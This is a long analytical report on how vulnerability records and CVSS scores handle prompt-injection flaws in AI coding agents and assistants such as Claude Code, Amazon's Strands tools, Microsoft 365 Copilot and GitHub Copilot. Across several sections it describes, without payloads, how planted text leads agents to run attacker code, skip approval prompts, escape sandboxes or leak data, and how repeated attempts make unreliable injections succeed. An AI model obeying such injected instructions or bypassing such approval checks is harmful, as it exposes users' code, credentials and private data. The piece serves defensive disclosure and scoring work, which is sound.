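Claude Code has one of the longest public vulnerability records of any coding agent. goard, a site that displays GitHub project information, shows 30 advisories that Anthropic published between June 2025 and June 2026, 29 of them with CVE IDs. RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counted 34 published records by November 2026. Three had a public exploit, but none was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

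None of the 30 titles contains the words "prompt injection", but several of the flaws depend on it. The 2025 advisories typically describe prompt injection without naming it, stating that an attacker needs "the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window", which is the text the model is processing. GitLab's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-55607, an escape from the sandbox that confines Claude Code's commands, uses the term. It says an attack required the user to run Claude Code on a malicious repository "containing prompt injection content".

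Other flaws resemble MCPoison because Claude Code trusted a project's configuration too early. A malicious repository could run commands before the developer answered the prompt about trusting the folder (CVE-2025-59536), and CVE-2026-21852 could leak the developer's API keys (Action1, *CVE-2026-21852*). A repository could also use CVE-2026-33068 to put Claude Code into a permissive mode without the developer seeing the trust prompt at all (OSV, 2026). Anyone counting injection flaws in Claude Code has to read each advisory to separate these flaws from those that require tricking the model.

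The counting rules are hard to apply to the largest recognisable group. Seven of the 30 titles refer to a particular shell command or feature that got past Claude Code's checks. Claude Code tries to work out from a command's text whether it is safe to run without asking. Researchers found that it misread commands using "echo" in August 2025, then "rg", "sed", "find" and others until February 2026. OSV's *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command Bypasses User Approval* (2026) attributes the "find" flaw to "an error in command parsing", and Anthropic's 2025 notice about "echo" gives the same cause.

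Separate IDs were correct for these flaws because Anthropic could fix each one separately, and did so over about six months. A single ID would have suggested to someone who had installed the "echo" fix that they were safe from the rest. The flaws are arguably all one, since judging a command's safety from its text is fragile and a different design might have removed the whole group at once. Separate IDs also make Claude Code look worse than a product whose vendor replaced the whole mechanism and published one record.

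For a few pairs of advisories, the titles don't make clear whether the later one describes an incomplete fix or a new flaw in the same feature. Anthropic published "Command execution prior to Claude Code startup trust dialog" in October 2025 and again, with a different ID, in November. It also published two advisories, four months apart, on bypassing a denied permission through symbolic links (files that point to other files). A sentence in the later advisories on how the IDs relate would have helped.

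### Automatic updates and an advisory without an ID

Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users receive a fix without doing anything. For one group of flaws in 2025, Anthropic also forced users off every version before 1.0.24. In this respect the tool is a little like a hosted service, and a vendor might ask why it should publish records for flaws that most customers no longer have.

Some customers still have old versions of Claude Code. In its advisories, Anthropic tells people who update manually to install the latest version, and a company may deliberately keep an old version on its build system to avoid unexpected changes. RadicalNotion.AI lists 268 versions of Claude Code that appear in at least one CVE record, which is too many to track without a scanner. Updates are also frequent. The June 2026 sandbox flaw was fixed in 2.1.163, while a macOS flaw reported in November affected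 every version below 2.1.251, according to rulestack's *Claude Code below 2.1.251...* (2026).

The one advisory without a CVE ID concerns the wording of a warning. Claude Code's prompt to trust a folder didn't make clear that agreeing would let it execute files there without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory. The advisory was nevertheless titled "Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution" in reference to Claude Code, and Anthropic rated the flaw "high".

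It is unclear why the advisory has no CVE ID. Anthropic was not yet a CNA, so it would have needed another organisation to assign one. Someone may have decided that unclear wording was a documentation problem rather than a vulnerability. I think the case for an ID is fairly strong under the current rules, because the vendor described a vulnerability and CNAs should treat under-documented security behaviour in a default setting as a vulnerability. The advisory has a GitHub identifier, so tools that use GitHub's database can find it, but a search of the CVE register won't.

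The published records also leave out behaviour that Anthropic considers intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic said this was working as designed.

### Amazon's bypassed consent step

Strands Agents is Amazon's open-source kit for building AI agents. Its package of ready-made tools includes one that runs Python code on the agent's computer after asking the operator for approval. Another tool, called batch, runs several tools in one go. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) explains that a crafted prompt could make the agent run an attacker's code by calling the Python tool through batch with a setting that skipped the approval question.

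The flaw existed only when an agent had both tools, so Amazon's temporary workaround was to remove either one. Under the rules on interdependent conditions, this is one vulnerability and gets one ID.

Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 by making the Python tool read the setting only from the environment in which the operator starts the agent, so the model can't supply it. This fix is better evidence than Cursor's that a model can be used securely. The model may be just as easy to trick as before, but tricking it no longer turns off the approval step. The fix also suggests that the underlying fault was in access control, although Amazon filed the record under the prompt injection weakness type.

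CVE-2026-78379 was the third such flaw in the package within a month. In each case Amazon had let the model control a setting that affected security.

| ID | Published | What the model could control |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18394 | 31 July 2026 | The proxy server for web requests that might carry login credentials |
| CVE-2026-18733 | 3 August 2026 | Whether the shell tool asked before running a command |
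| CVE-2026-78379 | 25 August 2026 | Whether the Python tool asked before running code |

AWS (2026) describes the proxy flaw, and AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes the one in the shell tool, which Amazon fixed in version 0.8.0. A new ID was the right choice for the Python flaw, even though it could be seen as the unfinished part of that fix. Amazon had removed the model's control over approval from one tool but left a route to it in another. The two tools still needed separate changes, and a developer who had upgraded to 0.8.0 at the start of August had to upgrade again three weeks later.

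MoviePilot, an unrelated media program, had nearly the same weakness. Its agent could run system commands, and hidden instructions on a web page could make the model mark a dangerous command as confirmed. VulnCheck gave this flaw its own ID, CVE-2026-77931, in October 2026. The record contains no evidence that MoviePilot shares code with Amazon's Strands package, so giving both flaws the same ID would have been wrong despite their similarity.

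Agents built with Strands, by contrast, contain Amazon's code. Amazon advises developers to patch any copies they have modified. A company that sells such an agent should not get a new ID when it updates the package, since the rules forbid treating a library update as a new vulnerability. Its advisory should refer to Amazon's ID. If the company publishes no advisory, its customers can use Amazon's record only if they know, or their scanner can detect, that the agent contains Strands.

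## Scoring an exploit that works only some of the time

A CNA normally scores the severity of each flaw, usually with CVSS. This suits a flaw in a document reader, where a malformed file that works once will generally work every time. Injection flaws are less predictable because a language model may follow a hidden instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next. CVSS has no field for how likely the model is to follow the instruction.

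### How CVSS 3.1 calculates a base score

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains CVSS. Microsoft used version 3.1 to score both EchoLeak and CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let hidden text switch off GitHub Copilot's approval step. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, an analyst chooses one answer for each of eight metrics. Each answer has a numerical weight, except the answer for scope, which selects one of two formulas.

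| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How the attacker reaches the flaw | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
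| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses into something under separate security control | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Four of the weights give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

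The last three give an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If scope changes, the impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. In both cases the score is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

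Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which means that an attacker with no privileges can reach Copilot over a network without much difficulty or anyone's help. It ends S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, which means that the attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity beyond Copilot's own security boundary, and no loss of availability. The calculation goes as follows:

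1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
2. ISS is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568.
3. Impact, using the formula for changed scope, is 4.717.
4. The base score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.

FIRST explains that its CVSS group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The weights in the formula are therefore not probabilities, and the 0.77 for low complexity doesn't mean that an attack works 77% of the time.

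### Where an unreliable attack fits

In CVSS 3.1, the chance that a model obeys an injected instruction can affect the base score only through attack complexity. Complexity is low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if the attacker can't succeed at will and must first put in some measurable effort. FIRST sets no minimum for that effort. One of its examples is repeating an attack until it wins a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

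A hidden instruction that works one time in ten is much like a race condition, which FIRST lists under high complexity, so high is the better answer in version 3.1. An attacker who keeps trying will succeed now and then with either one, so occasional success isn't a good reason to call the attack "repeatable" and rate its complexity low. The rating is crude, though, because the metric has only two values, and an attack that works 1% of the time can get the same weight as one that works 60% of the time.

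Version 4.0, from November 2023, has a better place for unreliable attacks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that version 3.1 gave the same penalty for defeating a security mechanism as for retrying until a race condition came out right, even though defeating the mechanism takes far more skill. FIRST therefore split the old metric in two:

- **Attack complexity** now covers only the work of getting around defences. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), it "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs.
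- **Attack requirements** is a new metric for conditions that arise from how a system is deployed or runs. The answer is "present" if, for example, the attacker may have to launch the attack "multiple times against a single target".

"Attack requirements: present" is the best fit for an injection that may need several tries, because the variation in a model's output is a condition of the running system that the attacker doesn't fully control. FIRST's examples are race conditions and intercepted network traffic, not language models, but the list is open-ended.

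An attacker may also have to evade a detector, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. Low complexity seems slightly more accurate than high for EchoLeak in version 4.0, although another analyst could reasonably disagree. FIRST includes the evasion of exploit mitigations under high complexity, but it also tells analysts to assume that attackers know a product's default defences, and it treats complexity as low if no "target-specific circumvention" is needed. Microsoft ran the same detector for all its customers, so an attacker who had found wording that evaded it would not have needed to start again for each company.

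Version 4.0 has no simple formula that shows how much the new metric lowers a score. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them with the Elo method used for chess players. The choice of version can change a score substantially. Amazon's score for Kiro Web was 1.3 points lower under version 4.0 than under version 3.1.

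Version 3.1 also has an optional temporal score, which is lower when nobody has working exploit code. One of its metrics, exploit code maturity, does depend partly on reliability. Code that works in most situations gets a weight of 0.97, a demonstration that doesn't work everywhere gets 0.94, and an unproven attack gets the lowest weight, 0.91, so reliability has little effect even here. Microsoft rated CVE-2025-53773 "unproven", which together with an official fix reduces its score from 7.8 to 6.8. But GCVE (2025) shows that NVD labels Rehberger's public account of the attack an "exploit". "Proof of concept" would have been more accurate and would have given 7.0.

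### EchoLeak with different answers

The record for EchoLeak includes no success rate, so outsiders can't check Microsoft's choice of low attack complexity. But they can easily calculate how much the score depends on that choice and on the equally debatable choice of no user interaction.

| Change to Microsoft's vector | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| High complexity | 7.5 | High |
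| Interaction required | 8.2 | High |
| Both | 6.9 | Medium |

Either change alone would have taken EchoLeak out of the "critical" band. With both changes, a company that patches high and critical flaws first would have patched EchoLeak after them.

GitLab rated its own prompt injection flaw, which exposed private issues, as high complexity. It didn't publicly explain the rating, so it's unclear whether the two vendors faced different attacks or applied the metric differently.

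### Whether an ordinary question counts as interaction

The EchoLeak email has no effect until the user asks Copilot about a related subject. Under the version 3.1 test, an analyst decides whether the attacker can exploit the flaw alone or whether another person, or a process that person started, must participate "in some manner". On a plain reading, the user participates by asking Copilot the question.

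The best argument for Microsoft's answer is that the user does nothing unusual. People buy Copilot to ask it questions, so an attacker can wait for a suitable one. In practice the attack is nearly automatic, and an analyst might see the question as part of the service's normal operation.

However, version 3.1 has no exception for normal use, and version 4.0 suggests that FIRST doesn't intend one. Version 4.0 divides interaction into active and passive. Active interaction means specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a security warning. Passive interaction is involuntary, and one of FIRST's examples is using a website that an attacker has altered to show malicious content. FIRST counts this as interaction even though the visitor is also behaving normally.

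EchoLeak's user interaction metric should therefore have been "required" in CVSS version 3.1, which would have given a score of 8.2. In version 4.0, it would be "passive". "None" would suit an assistant that automatically processes each email on arrival.

Two months after EchoLeak, Microsoft took a different approach to CVE-2025-53773. A developer has to ask Copilot about a project or page that contains hidden text, and Microsoft scored this as required interaction. Microsoft may have scored the two differently because the developer chooses the material, whereas EchoLeak's victim doesn't choose the email, but CVSS version 3.1 makes no such distinction.

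The choice of "none" for EchoLeak was not unique. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same vector and the same 9.3 score for another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that October. The flaw's description is too short to tell whether a user had to do anything.

### Why NVD scored EchoLeak lower

NVD analysts scored EchoLeak themselves and arrived at 7.5, as GCVE (2025) shows. They agreed with Microsoft that complexity was low and that no interaction was necessary. Their score is lower only because they found no change of scope and no loss of integrity. Changing only the scope in Microsoft's 9.3 rating gives 8.2, changing only integrity gives 8.6, and changing both gives 7.5.

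Both of Microsoft's answers are defensible. A flaw in a web application that affects visitors' browsers counts as a change of scope in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1, and EchoLeak used the victim's browser to send data out. The attacker could also insert a link into Copilot's answer, which is a limited change to data. But FIRST also says there is no change of scope if a valid path across the security boundary already exists, and Copilot had permission to read the user's email and files.

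NVD didn't explain how it scored EchoLeak, but the record's short description may have contributed. It mentions only disclosure, so an analyst who relied on it would have had no evidence of a crossed boundary or altered data. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), analysts cite the same lack of evidence to explain similar changes.

NVD's 7.5 happens to be the score Microsoft's vector would produce if its attack complexity were changed to high, but NVD and Microsoft assessed the flaw quite differently. Anyone comparing the scores should compare the vectors too.

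An analyst who accepts NVD's view of scope and integrity and counts the user's question as interaction would score EchoLeak 6.5. Also treating the attack as unreliable would lower the score to 5.3. Analysts who agree about how EchoLeak works could therefore publish scores from 5.3 to 9.3 and justify them from FIRST's documents.

### Why text from far away counts as a local attack

Microsoft's vector for CVE-2025-53773 begins with AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R, which describes a local attack of low complexity that needs no privileges but does need a user to take part. It ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, which indicates high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability without a change of scope. The exploitability score of 1.835 and the impact score of 5.873 add up to 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8.

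| Change to Microsoft's vector | Base score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 |
| Network attack vector | 8.8 |
| High complexity | 7.0 |
| Both | 7.5 |

A high complexity rating lowers this flaw's score by 0.8 points and EchoLeak's by 1.8. The weights are multiplied together, so the rating subtracts less from a score that is already lower because the flaw is local and needs interaction. The same unreliability in a model can therefore lower the score in one record by more than twice as much as in another.

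It seems odd to call this a local attack when the attacker could plant the text remotely. The record also looks contradictory. The version published by the CVE Program is titled "Remote Code Execution Vulnerability", but its description says that an attacker can "execute code locally".

In CVSS, "local" describes how the attack reaches the vulnerable program rather than where the attacker is. FIRST counts attacks that trick someone into opening a malicious document as local. Analysts should choose "local" when a user has to receive malicious content that could just as well have arrived on a USB drive. A source file with hidden instructions fits this because Copilot would behave the same way however the file got onto the developer's computer.

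The same guidance supports "network" for a different version of the attack. FIRST recommends "network" when the program that receives the malicious data also contains the flaw, as with a bug in a web browser. Rehberger listed web pages and GitHub issues among the places where an attacker could hide the text. When Copilot fetches such a page itself, it looks more like a browser than a document reader.

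Microsoft's 7.8 is right for a poisoned file but probably too low for a poisoned web page. When a flaw's scores differ between versions or platforms, FIRST says a CNA that publishes only one score must use the highest. Extending this rule to different routes of attack would give 8.8.

A CNA can also publish both scores. The CVE record format lets a CNA attach a scenario to each score, and the CVE Program suggests that AI labs in its pilot use this field to describe the conditions for an attack. Microsoft's entry in the field is "GENERAL".

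Disagreement over how to score malicious files predates AI assistants. The security company Tripwire complained that FIRST's CVSS version 3 documents contradicted each other, because the user guide classified malicious files as "local" while an updated example scored a malicious PDF as "network".

### Twenty tries at 10%

An attacker whose exploit works only some of the time can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%.

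| Chance per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sending twenty emails takes almost no effort, and a single success can leak the same contracts as an attack that works every time. Placing text in a popular code repository takes even less effort per attempt, because each developer whose agent reads it gives the attacker another try. If 1,000 agents read the text and each has a 10% chance of following it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

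The 88% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the attack always works at one company in ten because of a particular setting, and never works at the other nine. The average success rate is still 10%, but sending 20 emails to one company is no better than sending one. In a less extreme case, half of companies are immune and the attack works 20% of the time at the rest. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries at a randomly chosen company is then 49%. Any such variation between companies lowers the chance below 88% if the average stays at 10%.

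Repeating the attack also helps little if the developer has set the model to always choose the most likely next word, because the same input will then usually produce the same answer. And the attacker may not get 20 tries, since a user might report the first strange email.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker with their own copy of the product can test different wordings before sending anything, and learn from each failure. The attempts then improve, so a success rate measured with one fixed wording underestimates the danger.

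The same arithmetic applies to a vendor trying to reproduce a researcher's report. If an exploit works 10% of the time, a vendor who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time, so "could not reproduce" means little after a few attempts. Testing a fix has the same problem, since even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers can help by reporting how many attempts they made, how many worked, and which model they used.

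Impact metrics should reflect what a successful attack does, and unreliability should be scored under attack complexity or attack requirements. Some analysts might still want to lower the impact metrics for an unreliable attack because the expected loss is smaller, but this goes against FIRST's guidance, since the base score measures severity and not risk.

### How often scorers disagree

NVD's comparison with GitHub, the CNA for Cursor's 2025 flaws, gives an idea of how much two trained groups differ. Across the eight metrics for 40 flaws in general software, they gave the same answer 262 times out of 320, or 82%.

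Attack complexity accounted for a third of the disagreements. GitHub rated it high for 23 of the flaws, and NVD changed 19 of those to low. NVD gave the same reason each time, that its analyst had found no race condition, target-specific secret or interception of network traffic.

This matters for injection flaws because NVD's short list doesn't mention models that follow injected instructions only some of the time. If a CNA chooses high complexity for that reason, the analyst could easily change the rating unless they accept the comparison with a race condition. The CNA would have a stronger case if it stated in its description how often the attack worked.

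The two organisations agreed on the attack vector for each of these 40 flaws. That may be because few of the flaws involved an assistant that fetches the malicious text itself, which makes the vector harder to classify.

There is little research on scoring attacks against language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had three language models score 56 attacks, including prompt injections and jailbreaks, with CVSS and three other systems. The scores barely varied between types of attack, and they conclude that the existing metrics miss what distinguishes them. But some of that similarity may come from how the models score rather than from the metrics. There doesn't seem to be a published study in which several people independently scored the same injection flaws. Such a study would be the best way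 to find out how much of the 5.3 to 9.3 range for EchoLeak appears in practice.

### AIVSS and Microsoft's classification

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8 came out in March 2026. The system starts with CVSS 4.0 and adds factors that make a flaw more severe, such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. Spektion (2026), a security vendor, similarly argues that an AI tool's risk depends on what it can do and access.

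These factors would help a customer who runs the same agent in two places, once with access to a test folder and once with access to the payroll system. They are less useful in a public record, because the vendor doesn't know how each customer has set up the agent. AIVSS could also double-count an agent's ability to run commands, which already raises the three impact metrics in CVSS.

CVSS already gives customers a simpler way to adjust scores for their own circumstances. Suppose a company runs GitHub Copilot only in a disposable environment that holds nothing valuable. It can use the environmental metrics in version 3.1 to change all three impacts of CVE-2025-53773 from high to low, which reduces the score from 7.8 to 5.3.

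FIRST also allows others to extend CVSS, as long as they put new metrics in a separate group and don't change the existing ones. An extension that recorded a measured success rate would fill the gap directly. It would have to specify the model, the wording and the number of attempts, or the rates wouldn't be comparable.

Microsoft uses its own severity classification for AI flaws alongside CVSS. It seems to classify flaws mainly by the resulting harm, judging by how it treats text that merely enters a prompt. This avoids some arguments about attack vectors but makes Microsoft's ratings hard to compare with anyone else's. Microsoft also publishes forecasts of whether attackers will exploit a flaw, and it rated exploitation of CVE-2025-59252 "less likely" even though the flaw scored 9.3.

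### SSVC and EPSS

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. Many CVE records include CISA's answers to three SSVC questions.

| SSVC question | EchoLeak | CVE-2025-53773 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of exploitation? | None | None |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | Yes | No |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Total | Total |
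| Date of CISA's decision | 14 June 2025 | 13 August 2025 |

SSVC has no field for a success rate either, but its question about automation is a useful substitute. If an attacker can automate an attack that works 10% of the time, repeating it takes little effort, so the defender should treat it much like a reliable one. A low success rate can offer more protection when the attacker has to prepare the attack afresh for each victim.

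CISA's SSVC answers need checking like any others. CISA chose "none" for CVE-2025-53773, although SSVC has a middle answer for flaws with a public proof of concept and Rehberger's post was already among the record's references. That answer was unchanged in February 2026. CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then changed it to total within three days, according to the record's change history. The CVE Program wants the AI labs in its pilot to supply SSVC answers themselves where practical, and notes that CNAs don't commonly do so.

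The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 10 June 2026, CVE-2025-53773 had a score of 12.1%, higher than about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Exploit Intel (2025) lists an undated score of 5.8% for the same flaw. EPSS scores change as new evidence arrives, so anyone quoting one should include its date.

The 12.1% is the EPSS estimate of the chance that anybody will use the attack, which depends on factors such as publicity and available tools. It doesn't measure how often Copilot obeys the hidden text. An exploit that works every time can have a low EPSS value if nobody uses it.

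EPSS is particularly misleading for hosted services. EchoLeak still had an EPSS score of 7.2% on 16 November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed it for every customer.

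## Writing and reading the advisory

A severity score can help a security team decide how soon to look at a flaw, but not what to look for. For that, the team needs the CVE record and the vendor's security advisory. These are often very short for injection flaws, partly because the CNA Rules require much less information than a customer needs.

### What the rules require

Section 5 of the rules sets the minimum contents of a record. According to the CVE Program, the CNA must:

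- name at least one product and mark it "affected" or, if nobody has confirmed that yet, "unknown"
- state the type or cause of the flaw, unless it can't yet determine one
- summarise the flaw in English without contradicting the rest of the record
- link to at least one public page about the flaw, other than the record itself
- add any tag that applies, such as the one for hosted services

The rules recommend listing the fixed versions and giving enough detail to tell the flaw from similar ones. They don't allow advertising or credits in the description, so a researcher's name has to go in a separate field or in the advisory. Section 5 doesn't call for a severity score, a statement about exploitation or advice to customers.

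The CVE Program also says the written description "is becoming less important", because separate fields now hold much of the same information. A CNA may generate the description automatically from those fields. This is fine for a flaw in a document reader, where the product, version and weakness type are most of what an administrator needs. With an injection flaw, the customer also needs to know where the attacker's text comes from. No required field is meant for that, so if the description leaves it out, the record probably will too.

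The rules for advisories are looser. A vendor that is a CNA must have a public place, such as a web page, where it publishes information about the flaws it has assigned IDs to. That information must include the CVE IDs, not contradict the records, and be open to anyone without a login. Rule 4.5.2.1 only recommends publishing an advisory or similar information for each flaw, but rule 5.3.1 requires a public page about the flaw to exist by the time the record appears. If nobody else has written one, the vendor has to.

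A vendor may also give some customers extra details with restricted access, for example patterns to search for in their logs. The CNA should update the CVE record if something material changes, such as a fix becoming available.

### What a customer needs in order to act

Suppose a company learns that its email assistant had an injection flaw. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first. To decide that, and to do anything useful afterwards, the company's security team needs to know:

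1. Which versions were affected, or between which dates. Without this the team can't tell whether the company was exposed or which logs to search.
2. What kind of content can carry the attack. A team would check its mail gateway for a malicious email, but that would be a waste of time if the text came from a code repository.
3. What the attacker could read or do. An assistant with access to one folder is a much smaller worry than one with access to every contract.
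4. Whether anyone has used the attack, and how the vendor tried to find out.
5. What to change, including any setting that would limit the harm from the next flaw of this kind.

At the same forum, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security company, argued that CVE information should show more clearly how weaknesses combine into an attack. EchoLeak's record, for example, mentions none of the weaknesses that Aim Labs combined.

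### Five notices compared

The table compares five notices on four of these points. The Google Cloud flaw was an ordinary permissions error, included to show how Google writes about a hosted service. The Cursor row uses the CVE record that GitHub published, and the Claude Code row uses the summary of Anthropic's advisory in GitLab's listing.

| Notice | Versions or dates | How the attack gets in | What is at risk | What to change |
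|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | Version "-", no dates | "Ai command injection" | "Information" | Nothing |
| CVE-2025-53773, Microsoft | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12 | "Command injection" | Code execution | Update Visual Studio |
| CVE-2026-12715 in Firebase Studio, Google Cloud | No dates | A named request that any logged-in user could send | Other customers' source code | Nothing required, but consider replacing stored API keys |
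| CurXecute in Cursor, GitHub | Fixed in 1.3.9 | Prompt injection that makes the agent create an MCP file | Code execution | Update Cursor |
| "Echo" flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic | Anthropic deprecated versions before 1.0.24 | "Untrusted content" in the context window | Running a command without approval | Nothing for users with automatic updates |

Microsoft's description of CVE-2025-53773 is the hardest to learn from. It describes the flaw as "improper neutralization of special elements used in a command" and never mentions prompts, hidden text or AI, apart from the product name GitHub Copilot. An experienced administrator would probably imagine an attacker inserting special characters into a command, which has little to do with Rehberger's attack. Microsoft's part of the record links only to its own advisory, and the CVE Program added the link to Rehberger's explanation.

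Anthropic's advisory for the "echo" flaw does better by including a warning about untrusted content in the context window. A developer can infer from this that anything Claude Code reads might carry the attack. But "untrusted content" covers web pages, repositories and bug reports, so the warning doesn't help much with deciding where to search. The later advisory for CVE-2026-55607 is more useful because it mentions a malicious repository.

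The CurXecute record is the best of the five on this point because it names the file the agent could create. A developer who finds an unfamiliar MCP file in a project has something concrete to investigate.

Google Cloud's July 2026 bulletin for Looker, its data analysis product, is a good model for the many AI products that have both a hosted part and an installed part. Google told customers of the hosted version that they didn't need to do anything, and told those running Looker themselves to update as soon as possible, with a fixed version for each of eight release lines. A February bulletin for Vertex AI Experiments is much less clear. It lists versions 1.21.0 up to 1.133.0 as affected but states that "no customer action is needed", so anyone who still has one of those versions must guess whether that includes them.

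A vendor can name the type of content that carried an attack without publishing the wording that worked. Vendors have some good reasons to keep notices short, since details help attackers while some customers remain unpatched, and a competitor's assistant may have the same weakness even after a hosted service is safe. But the phrase "instructions in an incoming email" would have given attackers very little that Aim Labs wasn't about to publish anyway.

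### What "no customer action required" establishes

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the notice for one of the Copilot flaws of May 2026, states that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". The words "to resolve" limit this statement to the fix, so it does not cover any other action a customer might need to take. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* lists customer action as "Required" because that flaw was in an app on customers' phones.

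The notice for CVE-2026-26129 doesn't include the dates of exposure, what content could carry the attack, or which logs might show it. A customer can conclude from the notice that Microsoft considers the flaw fixed, but not that their own data stayed private before the fix.

Some of Google's bulletins leave the same gap, in cases where the earlier harm is easy to imagine. A flaw in App Engine, its service for running web applications, leaked request logs between customers. Google Cloud's advice was "No action is required. This vulnerability has been fixed." But the fix does not retrieve logs that had already leaked to other customers. Another bulletin covers a critical flaw that let an attacker take over other customers' repositories in BigQuery and two related products. Google reported that it had applied mitigations everywhere, but did not mention whether it had looked for repositories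 that attackers had already taken over.

Microsoft's notice also includes the entry "Exploited:No", and SC Media reports that Microsoft gave the same assurance about EchoLeak. This is useful because the vendor holds the server logs and may be able to see attacks that customers can't. But the entry doesn't show whether Microsoft searched months of logs or just received no reports of an attack. Injection attacks are also hard to spot afterwards, because the malicious email may look like ordinary business mail and the assistant is using access it is supposed to have.

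Google said a little more about a July 2026 flaw that could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine. It reported no evidence of exploitation "in production environments" and said it had set up monitoring to detect attempts, but it didn't say how far back it had looked.

A vendor that publishes a notice with few details may still have contacted affected customers privately. A customer who has heard nothing can ask when the product first became vulnerable, how the vendor searched for attacks and how far back its logs go. They should also quickly ask which of their own logs would record the assistant's activity, since many companies delete logs after a few months.

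Publishing CVE-2026-26129 counts in Microsoft's favour. The notice credits a Microsoft employee with the discovery, so outsiders might never have heard about the flaw otherwise.

### Maugeri's study of AI flaws in the register

Short descriptions also make the register harder to study. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. These were too many to read by hand, so he built a system of AI agents to sort them. In this "actor-critic" arrangement, one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system put each record into one of three categories, then matched those in the adversarial category to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI.

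| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: ordinary flaws in the software that AI products depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks aimed at the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records described traditional flaws. Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024 onward, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy were still poorly represented.

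The 670 records are not a count of injection flaws alone, because NIST's taxonomy also covers other attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. Those would make the number too high, but a classifier working from short descriptions will also miss some cases. It could easily miss CVE-2025-53773, where the word "Copilot" is the only hint that AI was involved.

Maugeri recommends more detailed CVE write-ups and suggests that future studies also use outside material such as the full advisories. Using the full advisories would work well for Claude Code but less well for EchoLeak, because the useful account of EchoLeak came from Aim Labs, not Microsoft.

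*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, reports 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. That implies about 1,580 in 2024, so the total for those two years is nearly double Maugeri's for five. Maugeri presented his results in October 2025 and would have missed the last months of that year, but this can't explain most of the gap. The two counts probably define "AI-related" differently, and neither is a good basis for claims about prompt injection.

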